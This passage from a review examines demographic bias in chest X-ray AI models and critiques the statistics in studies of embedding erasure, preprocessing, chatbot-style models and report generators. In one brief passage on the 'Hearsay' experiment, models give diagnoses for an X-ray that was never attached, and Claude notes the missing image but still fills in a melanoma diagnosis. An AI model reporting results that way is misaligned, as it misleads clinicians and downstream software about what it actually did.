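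In ordinary networks trained to detect cardiomegaly, the false-negative rate differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some networks trained with GroupDRO or DANN closed this gap and had a similar AUC.

GroupDRO's success is little evidence of what causes the gap, because the method works directly on the errors and could narrow a gap whatever its cause. DANN's result is more informative, because DANN removes information about the group and does not otherwise try to equalize errors. However, the researchers highlighted the networks with the best combinations of AUC and gap out of a large number, and the smallest gap among many networks is partly due to luck.

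For "no finding", the networks with smaller underdiagnosis gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of patients are ill among those it gives a 70% chance of disease. The networks with smaller gaps also had lower average precision and F1 scores. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when disease is more common in one group than in another.

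### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on X-rays from five other collections. The networks that were most accurate in Boston were generally the most accurate elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

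A network trained at Stanford called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford X-rays. When the researchers tested it in Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The network had not changed, so the gap must come from differences between the Boston and Stanford patients, images or labels. The network may still use sex as a shortcut that happens to do no harm at Stanford, but the gap alone cannot show this.

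A hospital that buys a model usually cannot know in advance how fair the model will be for its patients. The researchers therefore looked for a way to choose a network using only data from the hospital that trained it. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, the networks whose embeddings contained the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps on average than the networks that were fairest on the training hospital's data. Of the training methods, DANN gave the smallest gaps on the outside datasets.

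These results are weaker evidence for the shortcut account than their P values suggest. Those values are about 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing by low encoding and 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training, but a rank-sum test on two lists of 42 gaps cannot give a P value much below 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers evidently applied the test to 1,000 bootstrap samples of each average, as the CheXzero study also appears to have done. The conversion used for that study implies that choosing by low encoding did better in about 76% of random pairs of samples, and DANN in about 80%. Ordinary one-sided P values would then be roughly 0.24 and 0.20, though a test that paired the results could give stronger evidence. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports that adversarial methods such as DANN were only "slightly" fairer on new patients than methods such as GroupDRO.

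### How to remove an attribute from an embedding

Retraining a network changes many things at once. A more precise experiment leaves the network alone and edits its embeddings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this in four steps:

1. For each number in the embedding, they fitted a linear regression that predicts it from the attribute. For an attribute with two values, the prediction is essentially the average for the patient's group.
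2. They subtracted the prediction from the number, which gives both groups the same average.
3. They trained a new linear classifier to detect a finding from the edited embeddings.
4. They compared its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the original embeddings.

If *x* is the original embedding and *x̂(a)* is the prediction from attribute *a*, then

edited embedding = x − x̂(a)

dependence = AUC(original) − AUC(edited)

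Suppose one number in the embedding averages 0.5 in Black patients and 0.1 in white patients. After subtracting each group's average, a Black patient with a value of 0.7 and a white patient with a value of 0.3 both have 0.2. A linear classifier can no longer use the difference between the two averages.

The method can miss group differences that do not affect the average. Suppose that a second number is 0 for every white patient, and −1 or +1 equally often for Black patients. Its average is 0 in both groups, so the subtraction changes nothing. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, but a classifier that squares the number can separate the groups perfectly. Linear removal therefore tests whether a linear classifier depends on an attribute, but it does not erase the attribute completely.

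### What removing race costs

Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to 230,697 frontal X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. They tested 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For race, they compared Black with white patients. They tested 10 findings and six main models, none of which had trained on MIMIC-CXR, and measured dependence once for each combination of attribute, finding and model, for a total of 1,440 measurements.

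| Attribute removed | Encoding (probe AUC) | Average loss of AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Anemia | 0.672 | 0.009 |
| Race | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |

The models encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, but removing heart failure lowered AUC 12 times as much as removing race. Removing age lowered AUC by 0.012. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect in and around the lungs, and several of the 10 findings are names for those signs. How strongly a probe detects an attribute is evidently a poor guide to whether a linear classifier uses it.

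The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the patients' records was a better guide to dependence. Kim and colleagues measured it with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. The size of its logarithm explained about half of the variation in dependence, but not the difference between age and race. Their average values were almost the same (0.23 and 0.24), yet removing age lowered performance eight times as much as removing race. The researchers suggest that race is linked mainly to a few findings, and largely through other illnesses.

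The AUC change of 0.0015 from removing race does not rule out an important racial shortcut, because AUC is insensitive to shifts in one group's scores that can cause a serious difference in missed disease. In the earlier example, all scores in one group are lower by 0.4, which raises its share of missed disease from 15.9% to 27.4%. If that group makes up a fifth of the patients, the shift changes the AUC for all patients together by less than 0.003. Most pairs of patients come from the same group, and the shift does not affect their order. In mixed pairs, the shift makes some comparisons easier and others harder, so the effects largely cancel.

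### The racial gap of 0.069

In the second part of the study, Kim and colleagues asked whether removing race makes a model's performance more equal. They calculated the AUC separately for white, Black, Asian and other patients and subtracted the lowest value from the highest. This gap averaged 0.069 over nine models and 10 findings.

Models that depended more on race did not consistently have larger gaps. DINOv2, a general image model, tied for the highest dependence on race (0.0018) but had the smallest gap (0.056). A DenseNet trained on the NIH X-rays had the lowest dependence (0.0011) and one of the largest gaps (0.083). CheXzero had a dependence of 0.0013 and a gap of 0.059. These figures only loosely reflect how CheXzero would behave on new patients, because the researchers trained linear classifiers on its embeddings instead of using its zero-shot diagnoses, and because it had been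 trained on MIMIC-CXR.

Much of the 0.069 gap may be due to chance. In the same Boston data, Lotfinia and colleagues found a typical racial difference in AUC of 0.060, and the difference was not significant in any of 117 models. Their groups and labels differ somewhat from those of Kim and colleagues, who ignored findings that a report did not mention. Ignoring those findings leaves fewer labeled images per finding, which should increase the gap expected by chance.

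Two other results from Kim and colleagues also suggest that chance may explain much of the racial gaps. Averaged over the findings and models, the four groups had AUCs between 0.752 and 0.767, a spread of only 0.015, so the best and worst groups must change from finding to finding, as they would with chance variation. CheXzero's largest gap was 0.122, for atelectasis, which was marked positive in 97% of the images with a definite label. Asian patients account for about 3% of MIMIC-CXR, so the test set can include no more than about a dozen of their images without atelectasis. Kim and colleagues note that the 95% interval for the average racial gap, 0.027 to 0.183, excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real gap because a highest-minus-lowest difference can never be negative.

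Removing race left the average gap in the six main models almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gap does not arise from a direct, linear use of race. But the result was nearly certain in advance. The procedure subtracts the same numbers from every Black patient's embedding, which shifts all of their scores on any given linear classifier by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the AUC within the group stay the same. That AUC can change only because the researchers train a new classifier afterward. The experiment could not have detected a shift in one group's scores, which is the simplest way a shortcut based on race could work.

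Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened the racial gap slightly, to 0.079. In a separate test, removing these two illnesses together with age lowered the overall AUC by 0.026, but on average the gaps by sex and age did not narrow.

The study also reports larger differences at a fixed threshold, where FPR and specificity differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between age groups and between racial groups. The main text does not give these differences after removal, although they would be a more relevant test of whether race contributes to missed disease.

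### Erasure and missed disease at a threshold

Askari and Golnari measured errors at a decision threshold after removing demographic information from image embeddings. They used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen attribute from the data used to fit LEACE. They removed sex, race and age together from the embeddings that BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO produced for CheXpert images. They then trained small neural networks to diagnose disease from the edited embeddings and chose thresholds with Youden's J on a validation set.

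The table shows how much more often the networks classified sick patients as healthy in each group than in the largest group for the same attribute. A negative number means the networks made this error less often in that group.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| 80 and over | −0.027 → 0.035 | – |
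| Black patients, compared with white | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

This is the most direct evidence that a demographic signal in the embeddings contributes to missed disease. The improvement for patients under 40 occurred in all three repetitions on BiomedCLIP, with a 95% interval of 0.073 to 0.153. AUC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

The evidence on race is inconclusive. The interval for the change in BiomedCLIP's Black-white gap includes zero, and on RAD-DINO the gap barely changed. Each test set had 3,000 patients, of whom perhaps 160 were Black. The intervals come from only three repetitions, and Askari and Golnari call them crude. They did not analyze intersectional subgroups, so the experiment cannot show whether erasure would help Black women. The gaps by sex were close to zero before and after erasure.

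Linear erasure gives every age band the same average embedding, so a linear classifier must also give every band the same average score. This helps to explain the results for age, because older patients are ill more often. Suppose that 60% of older patients and 40% of younger ones are ill, and that ill patients score 2 points higher than healthy ones. If age had no other effect on scores, the older group's average would be 0.4 points higher. To make the averages equal, erasure has to raise the younger patients' scores by 0.4 points relative to the older patients' scores. The model then misses disease less often in younger patients and more often in older ones.

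Askari and Golnari's diagnostic networks were not linear, so this rule applies to them only approximately, but the result for patients aged 80 and over fits it. BiomedCLIP missed disease in these patients less often than in the reference group before erasure, and more often afterward. The results are differences between groups, so they do not show how much of the gap for younger patients closed because the model found more of their disease, and how much because it missed more disease in the reference group.

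The same mechanism explains much of the apparent conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues. They measured each group's AUC, which such shifts leave unchanged, while Askari and Golnari measured errors at a threshold. The studies also used different hospitals, and Kim and colleagues left out the "no finding" label, on which Askari and Golnari's underdiagnosis results depend.

### What remains after removal

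Neither study removed demographics completely. Askari and Golnari trained new probes on the erased embeddings, using both linear probes and small neural networks.

| Model and attribute | Linear probe, before → after | Neural network, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
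| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

A neural network could still identify sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings. Age remained easier to predict from RAD-DINO than from BiomedCLIP, and the gap for younger patients shrank less on RAD-DINO. This is consistent with the diagnostic networks using age, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

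Kim and colleagues removed demographic information with their own linear method, but a neural network could still predict sex and race from the embeddings, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The method itself may have raised these scores, because it uses each patient's recorded race to decide what to subtract. For example, if a number in the embedding were always whole, subtracting 0.3 from it in one group would leave decimals that identify that group. Real embeddings are less simple, but a neural network might detect similar traces. LEACE avoids this problem by applying the same formula to every patient.

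Kim and colleagues also tried nonlinear removal on five attributes. Removing heart failure or age still had the largest effect. Removing sex or race had the smallest, about a fifth as large as the effect of removing heart failure. With linear removal, the effect for race had been about a twelfth of that for heart failure. Linear tests may therefore understate how much a more flexible classifier could use race.

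### Changes to the image

Some of what a probe detects as race may come from the way technicians take and process X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical factors such as exposure and view influence race prediction. The view is the direction of the beam through the body. The beam usually passes from back to front if the patient can stand, while a portable bedside machine sends it from front to back.

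A model can miss disease more often in one racial group without using race if its miss rate differs between X-ray views and the groups differ in how often they have each view. Suppose it misses 30% of disease on standing X-rays and 10% on portable ones. If 60% of sick Black patients and 40% of sick white patients have standing X-rays, the model misses 22% of disease in Black patients and 18% in white patients. Setting a separate threshold for each view so that the model misses 20% on both would close the gap.

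View-specific thresholds of this kind reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis in Lotter's study, but they probably cannot remove the whole gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within each hospital, FPR differed significantly in 114 of 117 models. When they also held the view constant, FPR still differed significantly in 102.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, used three methods to change the images before training. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle containing the lungs. CLAHE increases contrast separately in small regions of the image. They trained DenseNets on frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with one image per patient, and tested them in Boston and at Stanford.

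| Method | AUC for race, Boston / Stanford | AUC for disease, Boston / Stanford | Racial difference in disease AUC, Boston / Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 / 0.623 | 0.764 / 0.742 | 0.033 / 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 / 0.566 | 0.759 / 0.696 | 0.032 / 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 / 0.593 | 0.763 / 0.738 | 0.035 / 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 / 0.624 | 0.765 / 0.738 | 0.028 / 0.071 |

In Sutariya and Petersen's experiment, cropping made race harder to predict at Stanford but not in Boston, and the racial difference in diagnostic AUC changed little at either hospital. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning without harming diagnosis. If they trained the race classifier only on Boston images, as their description suggests, the lower score at Stanford may mean that the classifier transferred less well, rather than that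 the embeddings held less information about race. They did not report how often the model missed disease at a decision threshold, so it is unclear whether cropping makes errors more equal.

The small effects also fit the finding of Gichoya and colleagues that information about race is spread across the image. The networks' embeddings also contained little information about race to remove. Even without preprocessing, race was hard to predict from them, perhaps because the researchers had already excluded side views and randomly varied the training images.

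### Whether a model should be blind to demographics

Many researchers who try to remove demographic information assume that a model without it would be fair. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues that the absence of this information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

Equal error rates don't require erasing demographic information, because a model can encode race and ignore it. Erasure also doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because patient groups differ in how often they are ill. Suppose a model has equal error rates, missing 15.9% of disease in both older and younger patients, and the illness rates are those in the example above. After linear erasure, with the threshold halfway between the shifted groups, it would miss 21.2% of disease in older patients and 11.5% in younger ones.

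A stricter form of blindness avoids this problem by making the embeddings of sick patients alike across demographic groups, and doing the same separately for healthy patients. This equalizes the error rates but preserves any bias in the disease labels.

Removing demographic information can also prevent a model from interpreting an image correctly. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs that can resemble disease, and Petersen and colleagues cite a 1958 article on such shadows. A model that recognizes breast tissue can allow for the shadow, but it then encodes something very close to sex. A method that erased this information could cause more errors in women.

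Age is useful for a different reason. Some diseases are more common in older patients, and doctors take this into account when a shadow on an X-ray is ambiguous. A model that does the same makes fewer errors overall but misses more disease in younger patients, which a hospital using it for triage might not accept.

Yang and colleagues (2024) give sex in breast cancer as an example of a demographic attribute that directly affects disease risk. They argue that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect, which could be large, small or zero. They say that race may affect risk indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, and that its effect can differ between places and change over time. A model that learned the association in one city could therefore apply it wrongly in another. They leave it to the people who deploy the model to decide whether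 it may use race as a proxy for such causes.

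## Tests of chatbot-style models that write answers and reports

CheXzero scores how well an X-ray matches sentences that the researchers supply, but it cannot write text. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* contrasts such models with instruction-following models, which write an answer or a whole report on request.

In a typical instruction-following model, one network turns the X-ray into embeddings and a smaller one converts them into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model receives these converted embeddings together with the user's prompt, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

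P(answer) = P(token 1 | image, prompt) × P(token 2 | image, prompt, token 1) × …

The image is only one of the inputs to each step, and the model can write a fluent answer even if the image has no effect on the probabilities. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) calls a model "visually reliant" if its prediction changes when the image is missing or uninformative. The paper warns that a model can learn to associate demographic words in a prompt with certain diagnoses without locating the disease in the image.

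Bias can enter through the X-ray, if the model detects the patient's demographic group from it, or through the prompt, if the user states the group. Either clue can also trigger associations the model has learned between groups and diseases. These associations matter most when the model makes little use of the image.

### Models that do not need the image

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Five were chatbot-style models given the X-ray and the question. Two were language models given only the question, and one was a classifier, built on RAD-DINO's embeddings, given only the image. This study is separate from Lotfinia's comparison of 117 classifiers.

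The researchers kept each question the same and altered the image in several ways:

- They swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the same, or one for which it was the opposite.
- They blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, or an equally large region elsewhere.
- They removed the X-ray, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

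A perfect system would keep all its correct answers after a same-answer swap and change all of them after an opposite-answer swap. The table shows the results for the chatbot-style models and the better of the two text-only models.

| System | Correct answers to all questions | Correct answers kept after same-answer swap | Correct answers changed after opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 69% | 78% | 54% |
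| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 74% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58% | 76% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 47% | 86% | 15% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the replacement X-ray had the same correct answer as when it had the opposite one, so its changes did not depend on whether the disease was present. The other three models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

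The text-only model was right 92% of the time on questions where the finding was always present, because it usually answered yes. Reporting only the false negative rate (FNR) can hide this kind of problem. LLaVA-Med-7B would miss nobody and have no underdiagnosis gap between any two groups. An auditor would also have to check false positives to discover that the model was useless.

Blacking out the marked region changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers of the three models that used the image. Under the same test, one radiologist changed 38% of correct answers and another changed 13%, since signs of disease are often visible outside the marked area. The models' results therefore do not prove that they relied on the wrong part of the image. On 200 questions, half of them about findings that were absent, the radiologists answered 86% and 82% correctly, and the systems between 50% and 73%.

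Lotfinia and colleagues found few differences by sex. Blacking out the marked region changed 37% of Gemma's correct answers for women and 25% for men, which suggests that the model relied more on that region in women. The comparison did not adjust for differences between women's and men's findings. The largest sex difference in accuracy, 5.9 percentage points, came from DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model that received no image. That gap must come almost entirely from the mix of questions asked about women and men. The study did not compare racial groups.

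### Differences by sex when the prompt does not mention it

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 1,500 CheXpert images for each of three findings, split equally between women and men and between positive and negative cases. The prompts gave no demographic information, so the image was a model's only source of information about a patient's sex.

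The models missed disease at similar rates in women and men. The clearest differences were in false alarms. Among patients without the condition, Gemini reported an enlarged heart in 60% of women and 51% of men, and Claude reported pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) in 58% of women and 50% of men. CheXzero had the opposite tendency, to classify women as healthy. The differences for Gemini and Claude may be due to chance, because the researchers calculated 27 sex differences, and one or two of the 95% intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if no real difference existed.

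GPT-5.4 ranked the X-rays best, with an AUC of 0.84 for edema, but it detected only 4% of the edema cases. Because it missed nearly all of them, its miss rate had little room to differ between groups.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found no significant differences by sex or age on the NIH X-rays after correcting for the number of comparisons. It did find signs of the chest-drain shortcut described earlier. A linear probe detected pneumothorax from the internal state of one model, MedGemma-4B, with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC fell to 0.63 when the positive cases were limited to patients without a visible drain.

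### Diagnoses without an image

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, isolated the models' prior expectations by leaving out the X-ray. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, described the patient in a phrase such as "I am a 32-year-old Black woman", and asked for a diagnosis in a fixed format, although the correct response was to give none. The patients were 32 or 65 years old, male or female, and white, Black or "brown". Vohra also used a version with no description, and sent each version 100 times to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

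The table shows the most common diagnosis for a chest X-ray and how often the model gave it. Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs and the lymph nodes in the chest.

| Patient described in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No description | Pneumonia, 7% | No diagnosis |
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax, 54% | No diagnosis |
| White woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 53% | No diagnosis |
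| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 43% |
| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 13% |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 41% | No diagnosis |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia, 43% | No diagnosis |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | No diagnosis |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | No diagnosis |

The effect of one attribute depended on the others. Describing a 32-year-old as a woman instead of a man changed GPT-5.4's usual diagnosis if the patient was white but not if the patient was Black. Claude named a disease only for young Black patients, and more often for men than for women. Gemini almost never gave a diagnosis for any description.

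Rewording the prompt for young Black men made little difference to GPT-5.4's answers, so the result does not depend on one phrase. Claude's answers about skin depended much more on wording. It diagnosed melanoma in 94% of responses to a 65-year-old white man who asked about a "skin mole", and in none when the prompt said "skin lesion". In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would record the diagnosis without the note about the missing image.

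Vohra notes that sarcoidosis is more common in Black adults in the United States, so the experiment cannot separate bias from knowledge of disease rates. But sarcoidosis is rare in every group, and pneumonia and normal X-rays are far more common, so a model that relied on accurate rates would not name sarcoidosis for three out of four young Black patients.

The experiment resembles a technical failure in which the software sends the model the patient's details without the X-ray. The experiment does not show how much these expectations would influence a diagnosis when the model also has the X-ray.

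### Race and sex changed in the prompt

To test for demographic bias, researchers can keep the image and change only the words that describe the patient. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, using 286 published quiz cases from across radiology, not only chest X-rays. They wrote eight versions of each medical history by combining four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) with two sexes.

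GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received each history with either the images or a written description of them. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and repeated every request three times, which produced 123,552 responses. GPT-5 diagnosed 80% to 82% of cases correctly from the written descriptions but only 48% to 51% from the images.

Of 288 comparisons between groups, 14 were statistically significant, 10 by race and four by sex. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased, and point out that the models were less accurate for Black patients in four of the ten racial differences. But they did not correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 288 comparisons would produce about 14 significant results even if race and sex had no effect.

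Six of the racial differences occurred in women when the models received images with the basic prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5 was correct in 48.4% of cases when the patient was described as a Black woman and 51.0% when the patient was described as a white woman (P = 0.0496). This is one of the few intersectional results for a general chat model, but it would not remain statistically significant after even a mild correction for multiple comparisons.

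Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to think step by step, produced no significant differences, so the researchers also suggest that it may reduce bias. The published accuracies show a much smaller effect than this result suggests. The last column of the table gives the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four racial groups, averaged over the models, sexes and types of input.

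| Prompt | Significant differences out of 96 | Average racial gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1.9 points |
| Self-consistency (repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results) | 4 | 1.6 points |
| Chain-of-thought | 0 | 1.5 points |

Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points. The number of significant results fell from ten to zero because many of the differences were close to the threshold and comparisons that share the same answers tend to become significant together.

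In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026), Saravi, Winkler and colleagues ran a similar test on 705 dental X-rays and found small but more reliable effects. For example, GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment when the prompt described the patient as Hispanic. The average shift was 0.05 on a five-step scale, equivalent to about one patient in 20 moving up one step. No combination of race and sex had a significant effect beyond the separate effects of race and sex. The researchers did not check which recommendations were correct, so they describe the result as sensitivity to demographic words instead of clinical bias.

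They also found that a prompt with the fields "Sex: Not stated" and "Race/Ethnicity: Not stated" could produce different answers from one without those fields. Using "not stated" as a neutral baseline may therefore give a different estimate from leaving the fields out.

In a chest case from *MedQA-MM* (2026), adding a race or ethnicity to the history changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis, even though the model also had the images. The case comes from a selection of clear examples, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

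### Why changing a word does not test what the image reveals

A prompt-swap test changes only the prompt and keeps the X-ray the same, so any effect must come from the words. It cannot show whether the model detects race in the X-ray. Suppose a model recognizes from the image that a patient is Black and tends to call such patients healthy. Changing "Black" to "white" in the prompt does not change the image, so the model could pass the test while still missing more disease in Black patients. A model that cannot detect race in an X-ray could still fail the test if its answers change with the word.

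Swapping the demographics stated in the prompt can also make the prompt contradict the image. If the prompt describes a man's X-ray as a woman's, the image may still show a man's anatomy, and the model may respond differently than it would to a real woman's X-ray. In practice, a patient's image and record usually agree, so both can shift the diagnosis in the same direction.

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) changes the image instead. It trains a network to separate the patient's self-reported race from everything else in an X-ray, then generates the image that the same patient might have had with a different race. This tests more directly what information a model gets from the pixels, but it assumes that the network can change race without changing signs of disease. That is difficult to guarantee when information about race is spread across the whole image.

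A more direct test would be to ask a chat model for the patient's race, but no published study appears to have done this with chest X-rays and a general-purpose model. In the closest test, *LMOD+* (2025) asked such models for the patient's sex and age from images of the eye. They were right about 50% of the time for sex and 25% for age, roughly the same as guessing. Networks trained specifically on such images can predict sex, so the images do contain that information. A model's failure to name an attribute therefore does not show that the model has not detected it.

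There also appears to be no study of how often a general chat model misses disease in Black women's chest X-rays when the prompt does not mention race. That test would be the closest equivalent to the CheXzero study.

### Unequal quality in written reports

A written report can be wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no answer, since it can omit a finding, invent one or put it in the wrong place. Researchers therefore score how closely the model's report matches the radiologist's. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) used such a score, where higher is better, to compare the chest X-ray reports that the model UniRG-CXR wrote for different patient groups.

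| Patients compared | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Women | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Men | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The racial gap is about twice as large among women as among all patients, and it disappears among men. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the study concludes that the model performs equitably. That conclusion is too strong, since the test may have had too few patients to detect a difference. The largest gap puts non-white women at a disadvantage, so it should be tested with more patients.

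### How FairLLaVA tries to remove demographic information

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, developed a training method to make report-writing models more even-handed. Like DANN, it discourages a network from carrying information about the patient's group. It works on the hidden state, the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes the image and the prompt. Training repeats these steps:

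1. A small classifier learns to predict the patient's age band, sex and race from the hidden state.
2. The procedure freezes the classifier and compares how well it identifies a patient's group from that patient's hidden state and from the hidden states of other patients.
3. It adjusts the report-writing model to shrink this difference, while still rewarding it for matching the radiologist's report.

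The quantity that the third step reduces is

penalty = average of log P(patient's group | own hidden state) − average of log P(patient's group | another patient's hidden state)

For example, if the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a patient's correct sex when given her own hidden state, and 0.5 when given other patients' hidden states, the penalty is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the hidden state contained no information about sex, the two probabilities would be equal and the penalty would be zero.

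The table compares LLaVA-Rad, an existing report-writing model, with FairLLaVA on MIMIC-CXR. Each gap is the highest group score minus the lowest. BLEU-4 measures matching phrases, RadGraph-F1 measures matching findings and their locations, and GREEN reflects clinically significant errors. Higher overall scores are better on all three.

| Measure | Racial gap | Age gap | Sex gap | Overall score |
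|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 6.2 → 0.6 | 3.4 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 15.4 → 13.9 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 6.2 → 3.5 | 20.0 → 5.6 | 2.2 → 0.5 | 29.8 → 28.5 |
| GREEN | 8.0 → 10.0 | 16.9 → 12.3 | 2.3 → 1.8 | 35.8 → 34.3 |

Most gaps shrank, especially those by age, but the racial gap grew on GREEN, the metric that most directly measures clinical errors. Overall scores also fell slightly, although according to the abstract the method does not compromise overall performance. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from worse reports for the groups that had the best ones. Black patients usually had the best reports in this dataset, so a smaller racial gap in report quality does not mean that the model misses less disease in Black patients.

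Bhosale and colleagues base their main claims on an "equity-scaled" score, which combines quality and fairness:

equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + gap)

The models' fairness ranking for race depends on the units used for GREEN. In percentage points, Qwen2.5-7B gets 5.6, LLaVA-Rad 4.0 and FairLLaVA 3.1, even though Qwen's reports score less than half as well overall. As fractions between 0 and 1, LLaVA-Rad gets 0.33, FairLLaVA 0.31 and Qwen 0.16. A fairness ranking should not change with the units, so the separate gaps and overall scores are more informative.

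The researchers also compared racial groups within the same sex and age band. The racial gap on GREEN was then 4.8 instead of 6.3, which suggests that differences in age and sex contributed to the increase in the table. This does not show how Black women fare relative to white men, because each comparison is between patients of the same sex. Some of the groups must also be very small. A breakdown of 2,000 test cases lists 51 Hispanic patients, 77 Asian patients and 87 patients in the youngest age band. Splitting those 87 patients by five racial categories and two sexes gives an average of about nine per group.

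Another analysis matched each patient with a similar one from a different group who had the same disease labels. The difference in GREEN scores between patients of different races fell only from 24.5 to 23.1. Bhosale and colleagues do not give the difference for matched patients of the same race, so much of the remaining difference could be ordinary variation between patients.

They also checked whether FairLLaVA's reports mention diseases about as often as radiologists' reports do in each group, which could have shown whether the model misses disease more often in some groups than in others. But their count marks pneumothorax as positive in 78% of Hispanic patients, which is implausibly high for an uncommon condition. The count probably includes sentences such as "no pneumothorax". If so, it cannot show whether the model misses pneumothorax more often in some groups.

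## Experiments on whether clinicians notice a biased model

A doctor who checks a diagnostic model's answers might protect patients from unequal errors by correcting individual mistakes, or by noticing that the mistakes affect one group more often and reporting the model. Most experiments have tested only whether clinicians correct individual mistakes.

### Why a pattern is hard to see one case at a time

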